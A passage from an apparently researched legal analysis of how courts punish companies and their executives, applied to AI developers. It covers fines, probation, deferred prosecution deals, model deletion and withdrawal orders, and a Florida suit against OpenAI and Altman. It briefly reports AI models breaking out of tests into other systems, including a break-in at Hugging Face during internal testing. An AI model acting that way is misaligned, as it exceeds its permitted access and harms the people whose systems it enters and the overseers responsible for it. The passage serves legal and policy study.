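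The Act set a higher maximum fine for a corporation than for "any other person", but it allowed up to three years' imprisonment without distinguishing between them. Doumar concluded that companies could be imprisoned too, because "imprisonment simply means restraint". He took this idea from tort law, where people can sue for false imprisonment without having been in a cell. One Virginia court had found false imprisonment where one person merely forced another to leave by a particular door. Doumar also checked with the local U.S. marshal, who said he regularly restrained companies for the bankruptcy court. The marshal could close the plant and guard it, or let the employees in and limit what they sold.

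Doumar sentenced the company to three years in prison but suspended the term, so the marshal never had to enforce it. He put the company on probation and ordered it to lend four executives to charity, full time and unpaid, for one or two years each. They had to be as senior as four executives who had taken part in the conspiracy, but they did not have to be the same people.

The company appealed, and the government conceded that the judge had made a mistake. The Fourth Circuit, in *United States v. Harford* (1989), called the prison term and the probation "a nullity" and left only the $1 million fine, which the company had already paid. The court relied on the wording of the Sherman Act and a 1959 Supreme Court decision. A newer sentencing statute, which Doumar himself had mentioned, authorises imprisonment only for individuals.

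Doumar had a weak legal basis, but the marshal was right that a court can stop a company from operating. Whether a court should do so is a separate question. The two bottlers together had at least 60% of soft drink sales in their cities, so closing one for three years would have given much of the market to the other conspirator.

### The deterrence trap

Doumar complained that a $1 million fine was just a cost of doing business. Congress has since raised the Sherman Act maximum for companies to $100 million, but Coffee had already shown that no fine is big enough to deter some companies.

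Suppose a company can gain *G* from a crime and the chance of being caught and convicted is *p*. A fine *F* costs the company *pF* on average, so it deters only if *pF* is greater than *G*, which means that

*F* > *G* / *p*

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the gain from the crime divided by the chance of being caught. If that amount is more than the company's wealth, no fine will deter it. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, which is more than the company can pay. Fines can deter this company only if the chance of catching it is above 10%. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. It matters less for people, because a court can threaten a person with prison even if they have no money.

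The trap resembles the judgment-proof problem, which depends on how much harm a company does, but the trap depends instead on how much the company gains from its crimes and how easily it can hide them. A company whose crimes are profitable and hard to detect can therefore be impossible to deter, even if those crimes do little damage.

Coffee expected safety crimes to be harder to detect than cartels. A cartel may involve dozens of companies, any of which might reveal it, but a single firm can keep a safety violation to itself, and people who fall ill years later may never learn why. The cold-storage company, for example, saved $200,000 a year by not paying anyone to read the program's logs. If only a leak would have exposed this, and the chance of a leak was 1% a year, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter it, but the company has only $10 million.

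A large developer is usually rich enough to avoid the trap. If it saves $50 million by skipping a safety test and has a 5% chance of being caught, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough to deter it, and the biggest developers could pay that. A legal maximum or a judge's reluctance is more likely to prevent a fine that large.

All of this assumes that the company decides as one person would. Coffee doubted it, because most of the corporate crimes he looked at began with middle managers under pressure to meet targets. A manager might have a 50% chance of losing his job if he obeys the law and misses his target, while the company has a 40% chance of being convicted if he breaks it. The crime may be far too risky for the company and still look sensible to him, because the company would pay the fine. Prosecuting the manager himself gives him a reason to weigh the risk of conviction differently.

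### Who really pays a fine

A fine comes out of the company's money, so other people end up paying it. Coffee says shareholders lose first, because their shares are worth less. Lenders are next, because their loans to the company become riskier. If the fine is large enough to cause a cash crisis, the company may lay off workers who had nothing to do with the crime. If it has little competition, it may also raise its prices and make its customers pay, even if the law it broke was meant to protect them.

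Judges know this, which is one reason fines have often been small. In the 1950s, makers of heavy electrical equipment ran the best-known price-fixing conspiracy in American history. The companies paid fines averaging $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year.

Coffee proposed collecting very large fines in shares instead of cash. If a company has nine million shares and the right fine is a tenth of its value, the court would order it to create another million and give them to a fund for crime victims. Each existing shareholder would then own a tenth less of the company. The company would keep its cash, so it would have no new reason to lay anyone off. Courts could also impose larger penalties, because most companies are worth far more than the cash they hold. Managers paid partly in shares would lose money. They might also lose their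 jobs if a rival bought the fund's shares as the first step in a takeover.

Fines paid in shares have appealed to scholars more than to courts. They let a court take more than it could in cash, but no more than the shares are worth. Such a fine would suit a large AI developer, whose value lies mostly in future profits, although the victims' fund would then have a stake in the developer's growth. It would not work against the cold-storage company, because its shares would be worthless after the leak.

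### Fines in practice

Since 1991 federal judges have had guidelines for sentencing organisations. For many crimes, the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused, and a figure from a table of offences. The judge then multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4 that depends on how blameworthy the company was. The multiplier is high for a large company whose senior people took part in the crime, and low for a company that reported itself and had a good compliance programme.

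The multiplier does not depend on how likely the company was to escape conviction. If the base fine equals the gain, even the maximum multiplier of 4 deters only crimes with a better than 25% chance of conviction. Deterring the company in Coffee's example, which had an 8% chance of conviction, would take a multiplier above 12.5.

Convictions of organisations are rare. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 218 in 1998. Of the 110, 92% had pleaded guilty, two-thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7% were publicly traded. Among the 78 that had to pay a fine, the median was $500,000, but a few very large cases raised the average to $38.3 million. The Commission's detailed tables show that six money laundering cases produced more than half of the $2.99 billion in total fines.

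The same tables show that 23 of the 110 organisations could not pay their whole fine. Small, thinly funded companies make up much of the courts' caseload, and they are the most likely to be in the deterrence trap.

The ammonia leak would probably count as an air pollution crime, and the multiplier formula does not apply to those. The median fine for air pollution crimes in 2025 was $77,500. The cold-storage company might pay less, because a federal court that orders a company to compensate its victims cannot also impose a fine that would reduce what they receive, and the neighbours' losses would use up everything the company has.

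State courts can be even more constrained. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission line belonging to PG&E, California's largest electricity company, and the fire that followed destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Courthouse News' *Judge Imposes Maximum Penalty on PG&E for 2018 Camp Fire* (2020) reports that Judge Michael Deems fined it $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, or less than $42,000 per death. He also ordered it to repay $500,000 in investigation costs. He said a human being convicted of the same crimes would have faced 90 years in state prison.

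The fine was a small part of what the fires cost PG&E. The company was already in bankruptcy because of them, and it agreed to a trust worth more than $13 billion for victims of this and other fires, according to Sierra News Online. California's utilities regulator imposed a separate penalty of nearly $2 billion. Civil claims and regulation therefore gave PG&E a far stronger financial reason to inspect its hooks than the criminal law did. The conviction added a public admission of guilt, which the chief executive made aloud 84 times in front of the judge.

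### Probation and monitors

Probation lets a judge supervise a company for up to five years. The judge can require it to report regularly, set up a compliance programme or accept an outside monitor, usually a lawyer whom the company pays but does not control. In 2025, 84 of the 110 sentenced organisations received probation, but courts ordered only 18 to set up a compliance programme.

Diamantis, who proposed treating algorithms as employees, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Punish a Corporation* that courts should go much further and make forced reform the only punishment for companies. Innocent shareholders would still bear the cost, but the money would go into running the company properly, which it should have been paying for anyway.

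PG&E's record shows the limits of probation. When the Paradise fire started, the company was already on federal probation for crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010. The judge, William Alsup, questioned the company for years about its power lines and the trees near them. When the five-year probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that PG&E was still "a continuing menace to California". A judge who thinks this about a person on probation can send them to prison, but Alsup had to release the company from probation. Nobody could sensibly have closed it, because about 16 million people depended on it for gas or electricity.

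A monitor at an AI developer would have an even harder job than one inspecting hooks, which takes a ladder and some knowledge of metal, because experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. The cold-storage company would be easier to monitor, because someone could check in an afternoon whether the program could still switch off the alarm and whether anyone was reading the logs.

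### Arthur Andersen and the rise of the deal

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff. It audited Enron, an energy company whose profits turned out to be largely invented, and its employees shredded large quantities of Enron documents as the scandal broke. A grand jury indicted the firm for obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a trial jury convicted it in June. Federal rules barred a convicted firm from auditing publicly traded companies, so it gave up that work at the end of August. A judge later fined it $500,000. The firm had almost ceased to exist by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

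The evidence that an indictment alone can destroy a company is weaker than Andersen's collapse suggests, although many prosecutors and defence lawyers came to believe it. Andersen's clients had started to leave before the indictment because an auditor that had approved Enron's accounts was of little use to them. Auditors also depend unusually heavily on their reputation and licence. In 2013, Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted in federal court between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction.

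Andersen's collapse still changed how prosecutors behaved. Ten months after the indictment, Thompson (2003), the Justice Department's deputy head, revised its rules for charging companies in *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*. Prosecutors had to consider the harm to employees, pensioners and shareholders who had done nothing wrong, and they increasingly chose deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company pays, cooperates and reforms, then drop them if it keeps its promises for an agreed period, usually a few years. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they normally file no charges. When KPMG, another big accounting firm, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, it paid $456 million and accepted limits on its tax business, and the department said it had wanted to protect innocent workers.

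These deals can change more about how a company is run than a fine can, because the company agrees to the terms and a prosecutor can ask for almost anything. That flexibility is also a weakness, since a guilty company may get a second and a third deal, and an innocent one may sign because a trial is too risky. Coffee had noticed something similar in civil cases. Most of the companies accused of fixing the price of cardboard boxes paid a total of about $310 million to settle, though two of the largest defendants fought the criminal charges and were acquitted.

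Boeing's case shows both the reach and the weakness of the alternatives to imprisonment. In 2018 and 2019 two of its 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program that Boeing had added to the plane repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the program, and suspended the charge the same day. They never charged it with the deaths. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to its airline customers, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty.

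The three-year agreement had two days left when a panel blew out of another 737 Max in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its promise to improve its compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. But Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of a diversity requirement in choosing the independent monitor. The rejection left Boeing free to dispute the charge again, Fortune (2025) reported, and after six more months of negotiation a non-prosecution agreement replaced the guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of accepting an independent monitor.

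Nearly 100 of the families opposed the deal. O'Connor agreed with much of what they said and wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". But he dismissed the case in November 2025 because a judge cannot refuse to dismiss a case merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest (Yamat and Stengle, 2025, *Boeing won’t face a criminal conspiracy charge*). The department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would have left the company with no further punishment.

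In Britain, O'Connor could have refused, because a deferred prosecution agreement there takes effect only if a judge finds that it is in the interests of justice and its terms are fair. Prosecutors who know this have less reason to offer a company a third chance.

### Exclusion, licences and dissolution

Boeing had a particular reason to avoid a conviction, which experts told Fortune (2025) could have put its status as a federal contractor at risk. American agencies can refuse to deal with a company they consider irresponsible, usually for up to three years. The law treats this as protection for the government's purchases, not as punishment, but a company that depends on government contracts may fear it more than a fine. After BP pleaded guilty over the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency barred it from new federal contracts for about sixteen months.

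Exclusion can only hurt a company that sells to the government, and the threat is least credible against one the government cannot do without. A large corporate group can also arrange for a subsidiary to be excluded in its place. In 2009 a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer pleaded guilty to marketing a painkiller for uses that regulators had not approved. The subsidiary was barred from selling to public health programmes, but Pfizer was not. The cold-storage company would automatically face a narrower exclusion, because anyone convicted under the criminal part of the Clean Air Act loses federal contracts at the site of the violation until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the problem has been fixed. If the company stores food for the army at that warehouse, this rule could give it a stronger reason to rewire the alarm than any fine it could pay.

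Exclusion is a serious threat to an AI developer and is easy to abuse. The government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from military suppliers involved no crime, and a federal judge found that most of it was unlawful retaliation.

Regulators can also stop a company that serves private customers by suspending its licence. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then took its cars off the road across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024. Cruise also paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement for giving federal investigators a false report. The suspension did far more than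 the prosecution to stop the cars, and it required no proof of a guilty mind. But California could suspend the permits only because it already required them, and a company needs no permit to put a program in charge of a warehouse.

The last resort is to end the company's existence. A state can ask a court to dissolve a company it has registered, though judges are reluctant to do so. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state dissolve the National Rifle Association over its leaders' misuse of its money, because less drastic remedies were available. A fine can have the same effect as dissolution. Under the federal guidelines, if an organisation exists mainly to commit crimes, the fine should take everything it owns. Gomez Jara (2020) observes that the law treats such organisations as dangerous objects rather than as citizens who have broken a rule.

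French criminal courts can do most of this directly. Depending on the crime, they can dissolve a company, close one of its sites, exclude it from public contracts or ban it from a line of business, in some cases permanently. These penalties are close to what Doumar wanted, though French law does not call them imprisonment.

Dissolution is a serious threat to a company with a valuable name and thousands of customers, but it means little to the owners of a company that rents its software and has no assets, because they can register another one the next day. To be useful against them, an order must also bind the people in charge and any new company they set up.

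### Incapacitation without prison

Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, argues that courts and prosecutors already incapacitate companies and should do it openly. His examples include bans on particular business practices and fines that take all a company has. He thinks the case for incapacitation is in some ways stronger for companies than for people, because a company has no dignity to offend. Locking up a person for what he might do later treats him as a danger to be managed and overrides his freedom to choose.

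Thomas argues on practical grounds that prosecutors and judges are bad at redesigning companies. They order elaborate compliance programmes with little idea whether these work. It is much easier to tell a company to stop doing something and then check that it has stopped.

In *Corporate Incapacitation*, Diamantis (2019) agrees that bans can be useful but does not think incapacitation should be a goal in itself. He prefers Jeremy Bentham's definition, under which a punishment incapacitates if it leaves the offender unable to commit the crime even if he wants to. By that definition a compliance programme is a kind of rehabilitation, because it tries to change what the company chooses to do rather than what it is able to do. Closing a business is easy to supervise partly because it is so destructive: "The hangman's task is always easier than the social worker's." When a court ends one of a company's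 activities, jobs are lost, whereas reform tries to keep the useful parts of the company working.

Diamantis also points out that probation and deferred prosecution agreements have time limits. If they were meant to contain a dangerous company, he argues, they should last for ever. This goes a little too far, because a ban could reasonably last only as long as the danger does. But he does accept that when a company is so corrupt that nobody can reform or deter it, incapacitation is the only justification left.

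The two disagree less about AI than they might about an accounting firm. A court could order the cold-storage company to stop using its program for the alarms and leave the warehouses open, so almost nobody would lose a job. Thomas's point about competence is also stronger for AI, because a judge can find out whether a developer is still selling a particular model more easily than she can tell whether its attitude to safety has improved.

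### Switching off the model

Some regulators have already given orders of this kind. The clearest examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which has made several companies delete algorithms as well as data. Everalbum, a photo storage app company, used some of its customers' photos to build a facial recognition system. In a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had developed with customers' photos. The next year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million.

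These were civil settlements about how the companies had obtained their data, not about whether the models were dangerous. Deleting a model takes away what the company gained from the violation, much as a court might make a thief give up what he bought with stolen money. The company can still build another. By the time of its settlement, Everalbum had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and continued selling facial recognition.

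The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to incapacitation. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system flagged many innocent customers. The FTC banned the company from using the technology for security for five years. The order included no fine, and the ban worked even though Rite Aid was bankrupt and had little money left to lose. A similar order would work on the cold-storage company.

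| Order | Nearest example | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | X promised an Irish court in 2024 not to train its Grok models on certain European users' posts | Train on other data |
| Withdraw a model | OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month in 2023, after the privacy regulator intervened | Run it in other countries or internally |
| Delete a model | Everalbum | Train a replacement |
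| Stop using AI for one purpose | Rite Aid | Use AI for other purposes |
| Restrict computing power | No clear example as a punishment | Run small models, or rent computers under another name |

If a model has proved dangerous, withdrawing it is likely to be the most useful of these measures. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Yet withdrawal from the market would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its models internally and had not sold them to the people they harmed. An order meant to incapacitate would have to cover internal use as well.

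Withdrawing a model can also harm innocent people. If thousands of hospitals and businesses rely on it, switching it off overnight could do more harm than the offence. A court could limit the damage by letting existing customers continue for a few months while barring new ones, or by disabling only the ability that caused the trouble, such as operating equipment without supervision. But a developer that expects a court to hesitate has a reason to become as indispensable as PG&E.

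An order to stop training would usually hurt fewer people, because nobody yet depends on a model that does not exist. It would set the developer back badly if its rivals carried on, so it is a powerful threat even to a company that could easily pay a fine. But it would be a poor response to the ammonia leak, where the fault lay in how the company had connected an existing program.

Restricting a company's computing power is the nearest equivalent to sending in Doumar's marshal. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so a ban on large training runs would be fairly easy to police. Many developers rent their data centres, and a court could order the owners to cut them off. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, so enforcing a ban on running a model the company already has would depend on finding every copy.

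Software is harder to confine than a bottling plant, mainly because it can be copied. An AI model is a file, so an employee could keep a copy, or a thief could have taken one before the court gave its order. If the developer has published the file for anyone to download, as many do, deleting the developer's own copy achieves almost nothing. A court can still punish the developer, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

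## When do the people who run a company answer personally?

Limited liability protects people only as owners. If a shareholder of the cold-storage company drives one of its lorries into a cyclist, she has to pay for the injury, just as a director or employee would. Victims usually sue the company instead because it has more money. The harder cases involve managers who gave an order, or failed to give one, but did not injure anyone themselves.

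### Taking part

Under the general American rule, officers and directors are liable for a tort they committed, ordered or approved, but not merely because they hold a senior job. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman whose home had been burgled put up outside lights. The directors of the incorporated residents' association ordered her to disconnect them. She did, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. California's supreme court let her sue the directors personally because they knew of the danger and had made the decision themselves.

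English law is more lenient toward directors. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a director who causes a company to commit a tort is jointly liable only if he knew the facts that made the act wrongful, even when the company is strictly liable.

The ammonia victims could sue the operations manager for neglecting the logs. But he never ordered anything dangerous, and courts are less willing to hold an employee liable for something he failed to do. Even if they won, his house and savings would cover very little of the $70 million that the company cannot pay.

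A manager who commits a crime at work is guilty of it like anyone else. Stewart Parnell ran a company that sold peanut products contaminated with salmonella, and the outbreak was linked to nine deaths. Prosecutors had emails showing that he knew about the contamination, and in 2015 a federal judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. Few AI cases are likely to have such good evidence of what an executive knew.

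### The responsible corporate officer

For some American crimes, prosecutors do not need that evidence. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Two shipments had inaccurate labels. Shipping them was a misdemeanour under the federal food and drug statute, even without a guilty mind. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, holding that the crime extends to anyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal transaction.

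The Court explained what this means in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff, who told him a vice-president was dealing with the problem, but the inspectors came back two months later and found more evidence of rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

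Prosecutors have to prove that the law was broken, that the officer's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that she failed to do so. She has a defence if she was powerless to prevent it. Once she produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Delegating the job to someone reliable isn't enough, particularly after a warning that the system has failed. Park had received such a warning in a similar letter about a warehouse in Philadelphia.

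The punishment can include prison. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an Iowa egg company, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the same statute. Each received three months, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 even though neither man had admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine covers only certain statutes, mostly about food, drugs and pollution. If a statute requires a particular state of mind, prosecutors normally still have to prove it. In 1991, an appeals court overturned the conviction of a waste company's president because the crime required knowledge and the jury could have inferred it from his job alone. No general AI safety statute uses the doctrine, but it can already apply to some AI products. Software that reads X-rays is usually a medical device under the food and drug statute, so if a company sold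 it with misleading instructions, prosecutors could charge the head of the company.

The Clean Air Act also applies to "any responsible corporate officer". Its crime of negligent release, the most likely charge for the ammonia leak, exempts employees who were doing their normal work and were not part of senior management. The operations manager might therefore avoid conviction while the chief executive faced up to a year in prison. Because the crime requires negligence, a court would probably still ask what she herself had failed to do.

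### The duty to keep watch

Directors also owe duties to the company itself. Most large American companies register in Delaware, whose courts hold that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn whether the company is obeying the law. The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million after allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge thought only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make directors liable, and that such a claim might be the hardest in company law to win.

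Directors breach the duty if they set up no system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems reported through it, but not if they are merely careless.

For years hardly any of these claims survived a motion to dismiss, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) did. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for such a company. The case later settled for $60 million.

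In January 2023, a Delaware judge ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. An officer must monitor her own area of the company and report serious warning signs to her superiors. A head of AI safety at a Delaware company therefore has a personal duty to report evidence that a model is breaking out of its tests and into other systems, at least if the break-ins are illegal.

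That qualification matters because the duty mainly concerns lawbreaking. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a huge cyberattack, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. Directors who ignore a dangerous but legal use of AI are probably safe from such claims.

The cold-storage company's directors are at greater risk of liability. Ammonia is the main danger in their business, and they had never discussed the program that controlled the alarm. But if they received regular reports about ammonia safety in general, the claim would probably fail. If it succeeded, the money would go to the company and, because the company is insolvent, would benefit its creditors, including the neighbours.

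### Britain's named bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it difficult to discipline senior bankers who said that someone else had been responsible for a problem. Since 2016, every bank has had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve each manager before they start. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager unless they took the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but it changed the law before the rules took effect, and the regulator now has to prove that they did not.

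The case most relevant to AI involves TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to check properly whether the supplier was ready. He had relied too much on the supplier's assurances, as a company deploying AI might rely on the developer's. The regulators did not claim that he could have predicted each fault in the software.

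Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Nobody appears to have been charged with it.

The banking rules make it easier to identify the responsible person, but they depend on a regulator that knows the industry and can refuse to approve a manager. Most AI companies have no such regulator.

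### Why executives rarely pay

Under the business judgment rule, American judges generally presume that directors made a decision honestly, with adequate information and in the company's interest. Courts therefore don't usually hold directors liable to the company for decisions that turn out badly. The rule is sensible because directors who had to pay for every failed product would approve very few products. It doesn't protect directors who knowingly broke the law or had a personal interest in the decision. Delaware companies can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

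A company can also indemnify its people by paying their legal costs, settlements and sometimes fines. Delaware permits this in suits by outsiders if the officer acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reason to think she was breaking the law. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of the rest, including when the company is bankrupt and cannot indemnify anyone. When Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to monitor the safety of the 737 Max, the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

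*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (those who are not also executives) of publicly traded American companies had paid from their own pockets. But insurance doesn't cover everything. Policies usually exclude proven fraud, and many exclude claims for bodily injury, which would leave out the ammonia victims. Managers must also serve any prison sentence themselves, and British financial regulators forbid firms to pay their managers' fines or insure against them.

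Large organisations can also divide knowledge among so many people that nobody seems to be at fault. A faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which could cut the power and disable the airbags, was linked to 124 deaths. The company's investigation described the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agreed on a plan and then did nothing. General Motors paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement in 2015, but prosecutors charged none of its employees. AI could make this problem worse, because one team may train a model, another may test it, and a customer may decide what it controls.

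### How often prosecutors charge individuals

*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between federal prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in 104 of those cases, or 34%, and few of those charged were top executives.

In some of the other two-thirds, perhaps nobody had the guilty mind the crime required, so the figure does not show that guilty people escaped. But many of these companies had admitted serious wrongdoing, which someone must have committed. In 2015, the Justice Department told prosecutors to give credit for cooperating only to companies that identified the individuals involved. The policy has changed several times since. Newer figures are less useful because they include many cases that had nothing to do with large companies. According to TRAC,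 a research project at Syracuse University, federal white-collar prosecutions of all kinds fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021.

### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, whose criminal investigation was still under way, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names five OpenAI entities: the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which governs the group; OpenAI Group PBC, the main for-profit company; OpenAI OpCo, which develops and sells ChatGPT; OpenAI Global, OpCo's direct parent; and OpenAI Holdings, which owns the technology. Because the state accuses each entity of its own wrongs, it does not need to pierce the corporate veil.

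It treats Altman in the same way. The state does not argue that he owes OpenAI's debts. It alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT" and chose which features to release. Nine of the ten counts are against him as well as the companies:

| Claims | Against Altman? |
|---|---|
| Four under Florida's consumer protection statute, covering unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and the collection of children's data | Yes |
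| Negligence and gross negligence | Yes |
| Strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn | Yes |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | No |
| Public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or safety of the public | Yes |

The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in spring 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day, that it cut months of safety testing to a week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. The state also alleges that in 2022 he told the board a safety panel had approved features of another model, when the panel had not approved some of them. Later, the state says, he claimed to have legal advice that a safety review was unnecessary. OpenAI's top lawyer wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

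If the state can prove that Altman overruled the safety staff, it will have a serious case that he took part. A Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that an individual can be liable under the consumer protection statute for dealings he directly took part in, without piercing the corporate veil. Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Many of its allegations come from newspaper and magazine articles, and several pages about Altman's earlier businesses are more about his character than about ChatGPT. The two counts of strict liability for defective products fit a chief executive poorly, because that liability normally falls on the businesses that make and sell the products.

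The state also has to connect what Altman did to harm in Florida. It alleges that ChatGPT helped Phoenix Ikner plan the shooting at Florida State University, but it does not list him among the people who used GPT-4o. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate suit over the shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

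Florida wants a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and on collecting data from children under 13 without telling their parents and getting the parents' consent. It also wants damages, including triple and punitive damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalties could reach $200 million. The state puts OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, so the company could easily afford that.

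OpenAI responded on the day of the filing by pointing to its protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said the company was "committed to getting this right". Altman does not appear to have answered the suit separately in public. The complaint quotes him describing himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person", a remark reported in May during a trial over Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.

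The parties then spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the count about children's data depends on a federal privacy statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Eight days later, Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court. It argued that it was using the federal statute only to show a breach of Florida law, and also asked that OpenAI pay its legal costs, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains. By 10 September, the federal court had decided that it lacked jurisdiction and had sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

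On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. The state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request also covers the chatbot's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations. Florida's lawyers cited the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, and argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly asked for such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

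*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that Attorney General James Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the state's request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

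Florida wants the injunction it is seeking against OpenAI to bind Altman too, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A court could then jail him for defying it. It might be able to do so even if the injunction named only OpenAI, because injunctions against a company normally bind officers who know about them. A county judge may also hesitate to control how a California company trains models used worldwide.

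### Proposals for AI executives

Several proposals would make an executive's responsibility clear before anything goes wrong. One is a signed safety statement, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a publicly traded company to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have seldom brought this charge, and the first chief executive to face it, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

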